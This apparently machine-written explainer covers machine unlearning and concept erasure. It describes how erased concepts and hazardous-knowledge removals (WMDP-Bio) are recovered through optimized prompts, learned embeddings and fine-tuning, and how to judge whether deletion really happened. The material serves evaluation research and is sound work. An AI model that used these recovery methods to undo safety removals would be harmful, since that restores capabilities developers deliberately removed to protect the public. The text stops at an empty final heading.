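# Recovering removed capabilities from AI models through inputs and through weights

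## Removing a capability from a model and bringing it back

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training examples. Developers want this because privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people request the deletion of their data, artists object to image generators that copy their styles, and some knowledge in language models could help someone build a weapon. Training a new model from scratch without the material is expensive and does not always work. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, but the new training run took 150,000 hours of GPU time and the resulting model still produced such images (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*). Unlearning methods instead alter the finished model,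 called the base model, to produce an edited model. Unlearning an object, a style or a person in an image generator is usually called concept erasure.

Researchers check whether the knowledge is really gone by trying to bring it back. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with French horns. Given the prompt "a photo of a French horn", the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, drew a recognizable horn in 99.3% of 500 images. After an edit with a method called ESD, it drew none. The researchers then searched for an artificial word to replace "French horn" in the prompt. With that word, the edited model drew horns in 81.6% of the images, without any further change to its weights.

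Pham and colleagues searched for an input, which is called input-space recovery, whereas Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, changed the model's weights, which is called weight-space recovery. They gave an ESD-edited model a little further training, and horns came back in 100% or 76.5% of images, depending on the kind of training. The two kinds took about six and four minutes on a single NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, though these times were measured for the cassette player, not the horn.

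### Where each kind of recovery acts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. The intermediate results are its activations, which change with the prompt. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then computes only with those numbers.

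Input-space recovery works at the start of this chain. A hard prompt consists of real tokens that anyone can type. A soft prompt, such as the artificial word that brought back the horn, supplies embedding vectors directly, with whatever values the search finds, which gives it far more freedom. One language model tested in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, so a hard prompt has that many options at each position, while a soft prompt can use any point in the embedding space.

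Weight-space recovery usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. Fine-tuning that restores what an edit removed is called relearning. Some relearning uses LoRA, a technique that leaves the edited weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices alongside them. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) restored Van Gogh's style to several edited models this way. This still counts as weight-space recovery because the resulting model has weights that the edited model lacked.

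An activation intervention changes the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a fixed vector to the output of one layer. The prompt and the weights stay the same.

The probe is whatever a test adds to the edited model (a prompt, training examples, an altered weight, a vector). A probe can give the model new knowledge. For example, enough photographs of horns would teach an image generator to draw horns even if it had never seen one. This kind of "recovery", known as re-teaching, would show nothing about the edit.

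### How an image generator follows a prompt

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A network called a U-Net estimates the noise in the current image, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats. These steps work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder turns into a full picture at the end. The tests in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) use 50 cycles.

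To train the U-Net, developers take a captioned image, add random noise $\epsilon$ to its latent, and adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise.

Both routes use the same formula in the horn case. Pham and colleagues used Textual Inversion, a technique from *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) for adding a user's own object to a generator's vocabulary. It holds $\theta$ fixed and uses example pictures to adjust only the embedding of one new pseudo-word until the loss is low. Liu and Zhang used two procedures. One, DreamBooth, also uses example pictures but adjusts $\theta$, with a second loss term on generic images to protect the model's other abilities. The other reverses ESD's training objective.

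The caption influences the image through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors $c_i$, and two matrices in each layer turn each vector into a key, $k_i = W_k c_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_v c_i$. The layer also computes a query $q$ for each region of the unfinished image. It compares the query with all the keys and outputs a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely, so the word "horn" can affect the region where the horn will be.

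Most generators then exaggerate the effect of the text, a step with the name guidance. At every step the U-Net makes one noise estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$, and one without it, $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$, and the program uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}]$$

The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 pushes the image further in that direction.

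### Two ways to erase a horn

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, reverses guidance. A frozen copy of the base model estimates the noise with and without the concept's name as the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the edited model to output the estimate without the prompt minus a multiple of the difference the prompt makes, so the words "French horn" now steer the image away from horns. The method needs only the concept's name, not pictures. Its variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes the U-Net's other layers and suppresses the concept more broadly, whatever the prompt's wording.

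Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each of the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ with the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{e\in E}\|We-W_0\,s_e\|^2+\sum_{p\in P}\|(W-W_0)\,p\|^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix before the edit, and $s_e$ is the text vector of the substitute chosen for concept $e$. The first sum maps every concept in the erase list $E$ to the output of its substitute. For example, an artist's name then produces what "art" produced before the edit. The second sum keeps the outputs for the protected concepts in list $P$ unchanged. The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute.

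ESD and UCE date from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is older, but researchers still use them as shared points of comparison. The 2026 Van Gogh experiment included both methods on that model. UCE can also be applied to any generator with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) extends weight-space recovery to FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

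### How a language model answers, and how an edit changes the answer

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A multiple-choice test needs only one round of this. Suppose the question is "Which of these is a brass instrument?" and the options are (A) oboe, (B) French horn, (C) cello and (D) harp. The tester gives the model the question and the options, compares the logits for the tokens A, B, C and D, and takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer.

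Removal methods for text typically use a forget set, which is training text whose effect on the model should be removed, and a retain set, whose effect should be kept. *TOFU* (2024) describes one such method, gradient difference, which fine-tunes the model to raise its loss on the forget set while trying to preserve performance on the retain set. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text.

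Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead. It fine-tunes a few of the lower layers so that text from the forget set produces a fixed random vector in place of the usual activations, while text from the retain set keeps the activations it had in the base model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{ref}}(t)\|_2^2$$

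where $M_\theta(t)$ and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ are the activations at token $t$ in the edited and the base model, $\mathbf{u}$ is the random vector, and $c$ sets its size. In practice RMU behaves much like a switch. Once a keyword from the forgotten subject turns up, the activations become distorted for every later token in the prompt.

### The yardsticks

The horn percentages come from ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. An image counts as a success if the classifier's first choice is the right category. A generator without the concept of a horn should score close to zero, but the highest score to expect is the base model's, which varies a great deal from object to object. Pham and colleagues got a recognizable cassette player from the base model only 6.4% of the time, so a recovery test that reaches 6% has restored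 nearly all of the original ability. The base model's score also varies between papers. For the same model and object, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues reported 15.6%, using the prompt "an image of a" instead of "a photo of a".

The classifier can also measure collateral damage. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased the French horn with ESD-u, accuracy on the nine other objects in their test fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. After the same erasure with UCE, it was 77.0%. An edit can thus reach zero on its target partly by damaging the model more broadly, so a zero alone does not show that the edit removed only the target.

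The usual test for language models is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 1,273 questions cover subjects that border on dangerous ones, and experts removed the sensitive items before publication. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a model should score about that after a perfect removal, not zero. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together.

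Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied both text methods, gradient difference and RMU, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 70% to near chance with both methods (25% with gradient difference and 26% with RMU), but only the RMU model still worked. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored here from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.78 and the RMU model 0.68. The gradient-difference model scored 0.13, which means it could barely hold a conversation.

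### Who can use each route

What a person can try depends on how much of the model is within reach.

| Access | Hard prompt | Soft prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text to a hosted model | yes | no | no | no |
| Can also insert embeddings | yes | yes | no | no |
| Has a fine-tuning service | yes | usually no | yes | no |
| Holds the weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |

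The first row is less restrictive than it looks. Many methods for finding a hard prompt need the model's gradients, and therefore its weights, but using the prompt only requires sending text to the model. Someone can search for a prompt on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one.

Users of image generators commonly insert embeddings, and they trade learned words as small files. One for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up around 30 KB, compared with more than 5 GB for a fine-tuned copy of the model, according to *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023). Finding such a word requires more access than using it. Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the edited model's weights but cannot change them. They ruled out changes because they considered fine-tuning on enough example images a trivial way to undo an erasure. Che and colleagues, by contrast, group embedding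 attacks with fine-tuning as model tampering. If attacks are classified by what they change, embedding attacks belong with prompts, because the weights stay the same.

People can get a model's weights if a developer publishes them or someone leaks them. A fine-tuning service gives customers indirect access, since they send training examples and the company changes the weights on its own machines. Li and colleagues proposed that such a company run the removal after a customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service, and that it keep the base model for approved users such as virologists. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could circumvent ESD even with access to the weights, and that developers could therefore publish an edited model safely. Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer repeat the removal.

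## What deletion means and what a recovery can prove

Whether an edit deleted the French horn or only hid it depends on what counts as deletion. Researchers use at least three definitions, and a model can satisfy one but not another.

### No information left in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the strictest definition. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Imagine a second world in which it is 1949 and every training document gives that year, and suppose a developer there trains a model and applies the same edit. If the edit deletes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way. They may differ by chance, because training is partly random, but nobody should be able to tell from them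 which world they came from. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the base model's weights and $U$ for the edit, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Learning the answer to a question gives one bit if there are two equally likely answers, and two bits if there are four.

This information definition only suits questions whose answers nobody could guess from general knowledge. It also suits facts better than concepts, since it is hard to say what the "other answer" would be for a concept like a French horn. Because there is only one real world, nobody can measure the quantity for a single fact, so testers measure accuracy across many unrelated facts instead.

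The definition applies to a whole procedure, not to a particular set of weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain why this matters in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step depends only on an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. For standard models and datasets, they found replacement batches that left out a chosen example and still reproduced the training steps to within a small error. The same weights can therefore arise with or without the example, so a developer could claim to have unlearned it without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot verify unlearning from the weights alone and has to check the procedure.

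### No better than a retrained model

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues use a retrained model as the standard. They fine-tune the edited model and the retrained model in the same way, on the retain set plus a few examples from the forget set, then test both on the rest of the forget set. After an ideal edit, the edited model is no more accurate than the retrained one.

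Whether this test can find anything depends on which examples are forgotten. A retrained classifier recognizes typical photographs of airplanes almost perfectly even if it has never seen them, so a high score on typical images is not evidence that information about them survived deletion. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on atypical images, of which the retrained model recognized fewer than half. They used small image classifiers because these take little compute to retrain.

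For a large language model, there is usually no version retrained without the deleted data to compare against. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) adds that outsiders may be unable to audit such a model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) still defends the comparison and extends it to the model's internal representations, arguing that output tests alone overestimate how well unlearning has worked.

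### Never produced for the listed prompts

The third definition covers only what a model produces. According to Liu and Zhang, concept erasure methods typically aim for

$$p_\theta(x\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}\mid c)=0\quad\text{for all } c\in\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ is the set of unwanted images and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ is a limited list of prompts. Liu and Zhang consider this prompt definition too weak, since it leaves every other prompt open.

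*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the same weakness in language models. The last part of a model, the decoder, turns internal representations into words. If an edit makes the decoder insensitive to a fact, the output can reveal almost nothing about it. The representations may still contain the fact, because they depend on earlier layers that the edit need not change. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing information from suppressing outputs, and warns that confusing the two leads to mistaken ideas about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

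### Where the definitions disagree

| Model | No information in the weights | No better than a retrained model | Never produced for listed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the listed prompts, otherwise unchanged | fails | fails | passes |
| Retrained, but the retain set implies the answer | fails | passes | fails |
| Knows nothing and guesses | passes | passes | fails |
| Knows the answer, but the tester's fine-tuning cannot bring it out | fails | passes | may pass |

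The case in the second row can easily happen. Suppose the forget set contains an article on the founding of the World Health Organization, and the retain set contains a report on its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A model retrained without the article can still infer that the organization was founded in 1948. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of unlearning implicitly assume that the remaining data reveal little about the deleted data. The retrained model may be good enough for someone who wants a document withdrawn, but not for a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge.

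The third row shows that the prompt definition can also be too strict. A model that guesses between 1948 and 1949 is right half the time. It would pass only if it never answered 1948, but a model that always answers 1949 reveals the correct answer to anyone who knows how the developer edited it. For the same reason, a score well below chance on a multiple-choice test can indicate hidden knowledge.

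### Proposition 1 and the model that had never seen a painting

Liu and Zhang propose a stricter criterion in their Proposition 1. Suppose an edit satisfies the prompt definition, but there is a small change $\delta_\theta$ to the weights and a modified prompt $c'$ such that

$$p_{\theta+\delta_\theta}(x\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}\mid c')>0$$

Then, according to the proposition, the edit has not genuinely removed the concept.

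The proposition doesn't include a measure of "small". It is also satisfied by any probability above zero, so a single horn in a billion images would count. Its most serious gap is the lack of a comparison model, because without one, re-teaching the concept would also count as proof that it was never removed.

*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen. The researchers trained an image generator from scratch on about nine million photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. When they checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand, they found no paintings, though about 0.7% showed some other art, mostly sculptures and logos. They then trained a small LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists, including Picasso, on 9 to 50 paintings per artist. On a measure of similarity to the artist's style, the adapted model scored 0.34. Stable Diffusion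 1.4, which was trained on millions of artworks, scored 0.22 when the prompt named the artist. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred the adapted model's version of the style.

If we treat the photograph-only model as the result of an edit that did nothing, Proposition 1 implies that it still contained Picasso's style. An adapter counts as a small change by Liu and Zhang's standard, since they use this kind of lightweight fine-tuning to demonstrate recovery. Prior exposure to art still helped. Participants chose Ren and colleagues' model only 31.5% of the time over a different styling technique running on Stable Diffusion.

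Liu and Zhang's results hint at re-teaching. They measured style with CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a text. For Caravaggio, the base model scored 0.226 and the ESD-edited model 0.099. After DreamBooth training on example pictures, the score rose to 0.971. Knowledge left over from the base model can hardly explain a score four times as high as the base model's, so either the pictures taught the model something or the score reflects something besides style.

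The direction of the weight change, as well as its size, can help show whether fine-tuning undid an erasure. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines both in networks that represent logical formulas. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses brought erased ones back, and the weights consistently moved along the line of the original erasure, which random drift would not explain. This suggests that the fine-tuning undid the edit, which could not happen in a model that never knew the concept.

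### An account of what came from where

A recovery test needs to separate what the weights contained from what the probe supplied. Let $Y$ be the answers, $W$ the edited weights and $P$ the probe. The chain rule of information theory gives

$$I(Y;W,P)=I(Y;W)+I(Y;P\mid W)$$

The first term on the right is what the weights reveal by themselves, which is zero if the edit meets the information definition. The second is what the probe adds for someone who already has the weights. The model's responses $R$ depend only on the weights, the probe, the questions and perhaps some random numbers. Processing cannot create information about $Y$, a principle called the data processing inequality, so $I(Y;R)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;W,P)$. It follows that

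$$I(Y;W)\ \ge\ I(Y;R)-I(Y;P\mid W)$$

In words, any recovered information beyond what the probe supplied must have come from the weights.

Mara, Tobin, Lena and Idris are four invented people whose birthdays are equally likely to fall in any of the four seasons. Each person's birth season contains 2 bits of information, and all four people's birth seasons together contain 8 bits.

| Seasons in the weights | Seasons in the probe | Expected score | Bits recovered | Bits added by the probe | Bits from the weights |
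|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | none | 4 of 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| none | Mara, Tobin | 2.5 of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mara, Tobin | Mara, Lena | 3.25 of 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row the edit was perfect, yet the score is 63%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the third, the probe adds only 2 bits, because Mara's season was already in the weights. A tester would not know that and would have to subtract all 4 bits in the probe, which leaves 2. Subtracting all 4 understates what the weights held, but it avoids wrongly concluding that a clean model still holds the deleted information.

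A simpler solution is to score only the people the probe leaves out. Deeb and Roger do this when they fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does the same with an edited model, fine-tuning it on part of the forget set, and reports that little knowledge of the rest came back.

### Which probes can add knowledge

Suppose a program searches for a prompt $P$ using only the edited weights $W$, the questions and random numbers. Anyone who has the weights could run the same search, so however long it takes, the prompt adds no information about the answers $Y$ beyond what is in the weights, or $I(Y;P\mid W)=0$. Whatever the prompt elicits was therefore already in the weights.

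But if the search also uses something that contains the answers, the recovered knowledge may have come from there. Enhanced GCG, a search method for language models, favors prompts that bring the edited model's activations closer to those of the base model. Because the base model contains the answers, some of them could end up in the prompt. The artificial word and the DreamBooth training that restored the horn could also have added knowledge, since both relied on example pictures.

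Liu and Zhang's other procedure uses no pictures. It trains the edited model toward a target noise estimate, but their paper does not make clear which model computes that target. The formula uses a different symbol for this network than for the edited model, which suggests the base model, while the discussion of results refers to signals inside the edited model. If the base model computes the target, the procedure could copy the concept back in, and the recovery would prove much less.

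A probe can add at most as many bits as it contains. Feng and colleagues applied this limit to a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000. It has room for $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500$ bits. They estimated that 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions requires roughly 1,430 bits, which would just fit. That estimate is too high, because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. The least information per question that allows an accuracy of $a$ is

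$$2+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{3}$$

For 55% this is about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits for the whole test, and the prompt could easily hold that much. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the others could have entered the prompt only through the models it consulted.

To show that such leakage is possible, Feng and colleagues trained a model on the answers to WMDP-Bio until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a prompt on it. When they gave that prompt to the original model, which had not been trained on the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried answers across, or it may have helped the model use biology it had already learned, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Feng and colleagues recommend stating an "injection budget" for every test, which is a limit on how much information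 the probe may bring in.

The limit is of little use for soft prompts, because the 30 KB files in which users trade learned words can hold about 240,000 bits. Choosing the best of $n$ attempts by checking them against the right answers adds very little, at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Deeb and Roger report the best result from six learning rates and six rounds of training, so their choice adds at most about 5 bits, while the answers to their 157 test questions contain 314 bits.

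A probe can give an image model much of the erased concept without using any words. Lu and colleagues had the base model begin a picture and the edited model finish it. For STEREO, an erasure method built to withstand adversarial prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in 3.2% of the pictures when the base model did the first 5 of 50 steps, and in 21.2% when it did the first 10. This increase is consistent with the unfinished picture supplying part of the concept.

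Lu and colleagues also asked edited models to fill in a missing part of a picture. When the model had been edited with gradient ascent, the classifier recognized the erased concept in 0.6% of images made from an ordinary prompt, but in 61.7% of the completed pictures. Most of that higher score probably reflects the part of the picture that the researchers provided, because the classifier saw the whole image. They also scored the filled-in area separately, which is a fairer test.

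### Information that needs a key

There is one odd case in which the account charges the probe for something it did not contain. Suppose Mara and Tobin were each born in the first half of the year (0) or the second (1), independently of each other. Let $T$ be Mara's half and $V$ be Tobin's, and let the edited weights keep only

$$W=T\ \text{xor}\ V$$

which is 0 if the halves match and 1 if they differ. The weights alone reveal nothing about Tobin's half, and neither does Mara's half alone. Together they reveal it completely. If the probe is Mara's half, then $I(V;W)=0$ and $I(V;P\mid W)=1$, so the whole bit appears under the probe.

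An edit that left such weights would meet the information definition for Tobin's birthday and for Mara's separately, but not for the pair, because the weights still hold one bit about the two together. The definition therefore has to apply to all the forgotten facts at once. Comparing the edited model with one that never learned the birthdays would also reveal the remaining bit, because giving both models Mara's birthday would help only the edited one predict Tobin's.

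### False alarms, misses and two controls

A recovery test gives a false alarm if it attributes to the weights knowledge they did not contain. It misses if it fails to find knowledge they did contain. These two errors need separate controls.

A tester checks for false alarms by applying the same probe to a model known to lack the knowledge. That model's score shows how much of a result can come from the probe itself, patterns in the questions and luck. Deeb and Roger made up random names and birth years, then fine-tuned a model that had never learned any of them on some and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Luck alone commonly moves a score on 157 questions by three or four points, and 31.2% was the best of several attempts, so the questions probably contained no patterns that helped the model answer.

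TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, did worse on a similar check. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of the questions. The model then answered questions about other TOFU authors more accurately, even though it could not have known about them. Without this control, a tester would have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

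*Conditional probing* (2021) makes a similar subtraction to study what a model's internal representations contain. It measures how well a small classifier performs with some baseline information plus the representations, then subtracts the performance with the representations replaced by zeros.

To detect misses, the tester needs a model known to still contain the suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger built one by freezing the second half of a model's layers and training the first half on random birthdays until the model answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference on the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. The layers that had learned the facts were unchanged, so the information was still there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays but stayed at 82% on the ones the model was supposed to keep. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the suppressed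 birthdays back to 83%. By the formula above, that requires at least 1.07 bits per birthday, compared with 0.01 for the 31.2% accuracy of a model that never learned them.

Siddiqui and colleagues used retrained models as the first kind of control. After further training on the retain set alone, several edited classifiers' accuracy on forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed near 50%. A retrained model is the right comparison if the aim is to remove the influence of certain data. If the aim is to remove a fact, the comparison model must also be unable to infer that fact from the remaining data.

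### Why a failed recovery is weak evidence

A single successful probe shows that knowledge survived, once whatever the probe itself supplied is subtracted. Failed probes cannot prove deletion, because deletion means that no probe could succeed, and no one can try them all. Deeb and Roger write that their test does not guarantee removal. For example, if an edit hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not recover the others.

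The more often a test misses hidden knowledge, the weaker a failure is as evidence that the knowledge is gone. In a made-up example, suppose a tester thinks an edited model is equally likely to have hidden knowledge or to lack it. The test succeeds on 60% of models known to have hidden knowledge and gives a false alarm on 5% of models known to lack it. A success raises the probability of hidden knowledge from 50% to 92%, but a failure lowers it only to 30%. If the test caught 95% of the models with hidden knowledge, a failure would lower the probability to 5%.

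Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays comes closer to the second situation. When they used gradient difference without freezing any layers, fine-tuning restored less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is not far from guessing. Since they had both controls for the same kind of facts, the failure to recover the birthdays is fairly good evidence that they were gone. The evidence would be stronger if they had tested more than one kind of hiding, because an ordinary edit may hide facts in a way their artificial model did not.

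A simple probe can recover more than an elaborate one. When Lu and colleagues tested the erasure method ESD-u, optimizing prompts brought the erased concepts back in 16.6% of images. Adding random noise between the denoising steps and keeping the best of several runs brought them back in 27.7%. Testing with optimized prompts alone would have underestimated how much the model retained.

Some information may be present and still be out of reach of any practical probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages as an example. In the ordinary mathematical sense, an intercepted message contains all the information in the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing. They therefore define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of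 prediction methods:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(W\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid W)$$

The two terms on the right are the lowest average prediction loss that any method in the family can reach, first without $W$ and then with it. If the family includes every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. A recovery test estimates the result for a much smaller family, the probes that the tester tried. In principle, a developer could build a model that gives certain answers only after a long secret password. The knowledge would still be in the weights, but a tester without the password might never find it.

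## Optimized inputs that recover erased concepts in image generators

Given the edited model's weights, a program can calculate an input that makes an image generator produce an erased concept again. Researchers have searched both of the generator's inputs, the prompt and the random noise from which the picture starts.

### How Textual Inversion finds a new word

The artificial word for the French horn came from Textual Inversion, a technique described in *An Image is Worth One Word*. The user supplies three to five photographs of an object, such as a particular mug, and chooses a made-up word for it, written $S_*$.

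1. It adds $S_*$ to the vocabulary and gives it the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture", as a starting point.
2. It picks one of the photographs and adds a random amount of noise to its latent.
3. It puts $S_*$ into a neutral caption, such as "A photo of $S_*$", and has the model estimate the noise.
4. It calculates how each number in the embedding affects the error, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce it.
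5. It goes back to step 2, 5,000 times in the original experiments.

The search is looking for the vector

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)\|_2^2$$

where $c_v$ is the encoded caption with $v$ as the embedding of $S_*$. This is the generator's training loss again, except that only $v$ changes and everything else, including the text encoder, stays frozen. The finished word works like any other, so a user can ask for "an oil painting of $S_*$". Because each picture starts from fresh noise, the word produces new views of the object rather than copies of the photographs.

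### Seven erasure methods and ten objects

Pham and colleagues tested ten ImageNet objects, including the horn, with every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they knew of. They named the test Concept Inversion and learned each word from 30 example pictures in 1,000 steps. The table gives the average share of images in which the classifier recognized the object. The base model scored 77.9% with the objects' ordinary names.

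| Method | What it does | Ordinary name | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | steers away from the concept | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | maps the name to a substitute | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | trains the name to produce a substitute | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | weakens attention to the name | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | trains the name to produce other images, while protecting important weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
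| Negative Prompt | changes guidance only | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | changes guidance only | 23.0% | 79.5% |

Recovery varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. The base model drew parachutes and golf balls equally well (96.2% each), but after ESD, a learned word recovered parachutes 94.2% of the time and golf balls only 28.6%. After Forget-Me-Not, it recovered no churches or springer spaniels. Pham and colleagues note that where their test failed to recover a concept, the edited model could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts.

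Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion don't change the model's weights, so the concept is still in the model, but standard Textual Inversion failed to recover it against either method. This is probably because its loss uses the model's noise estimate before guidance, while these two methods act during guidance, so a learned word can fit the example pictures and still fail to produce the concept. Pham and colleagues recovered the concepts only after they included the guidance step in the loss. If they had tried only the standard search, they could have mistakenly concluded that both methods had erased the concepts.

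Fifty participants judged how well artistic styles were recovered. They looked at five real works by an artist and one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it had the same style. Pictures that the edited models generated from the artist's name averaged 1.31. Pictures generated with a learned word averaged 3.7, higher than the base model's pictures. Some objects show the same pattern. The ESD model generated recognizable churches 87.4% of the time with a learned word, compared with 79.6% for the base model with the word "church". Either the example pictures added information that the base model lacked, or the search found a prompt that worked better than the ordinary name for something the base model could already generate.

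### Erasure as an input filter

Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure methods may be acting as input filters. If so, the edited model no longer responds to the concept's name and similar prompts, but it can still draw the concept from some other inputs. As further evidence, they report that words learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style in the base model. That result is ambiguous, since a word that described the style in general visual terms would also work in both models.

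It is more informative to do the reverse, learning a new word on the base model and then using it in the edited one. If the edit blocked only the concept's name, the new word should still work. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, ran this test on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, and used an object detector to check the output for them. They learned a separate word from each reference picture, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Pham and colleagues. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested Receler, a method that trains the model to withstand adversarial prompts.

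| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Word learned on the base model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Word learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

Most words that worked in the base model failed in the edited ones, so the edits must block much more than the name. Searching the edited model itself finds inputs that the edit missed, but someone without the edited weights can also get closer to such inputs. When Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the reference pictures before learning words on the base model, the rate rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE but hardly changed for Receler.

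### Concepts the model had never seen

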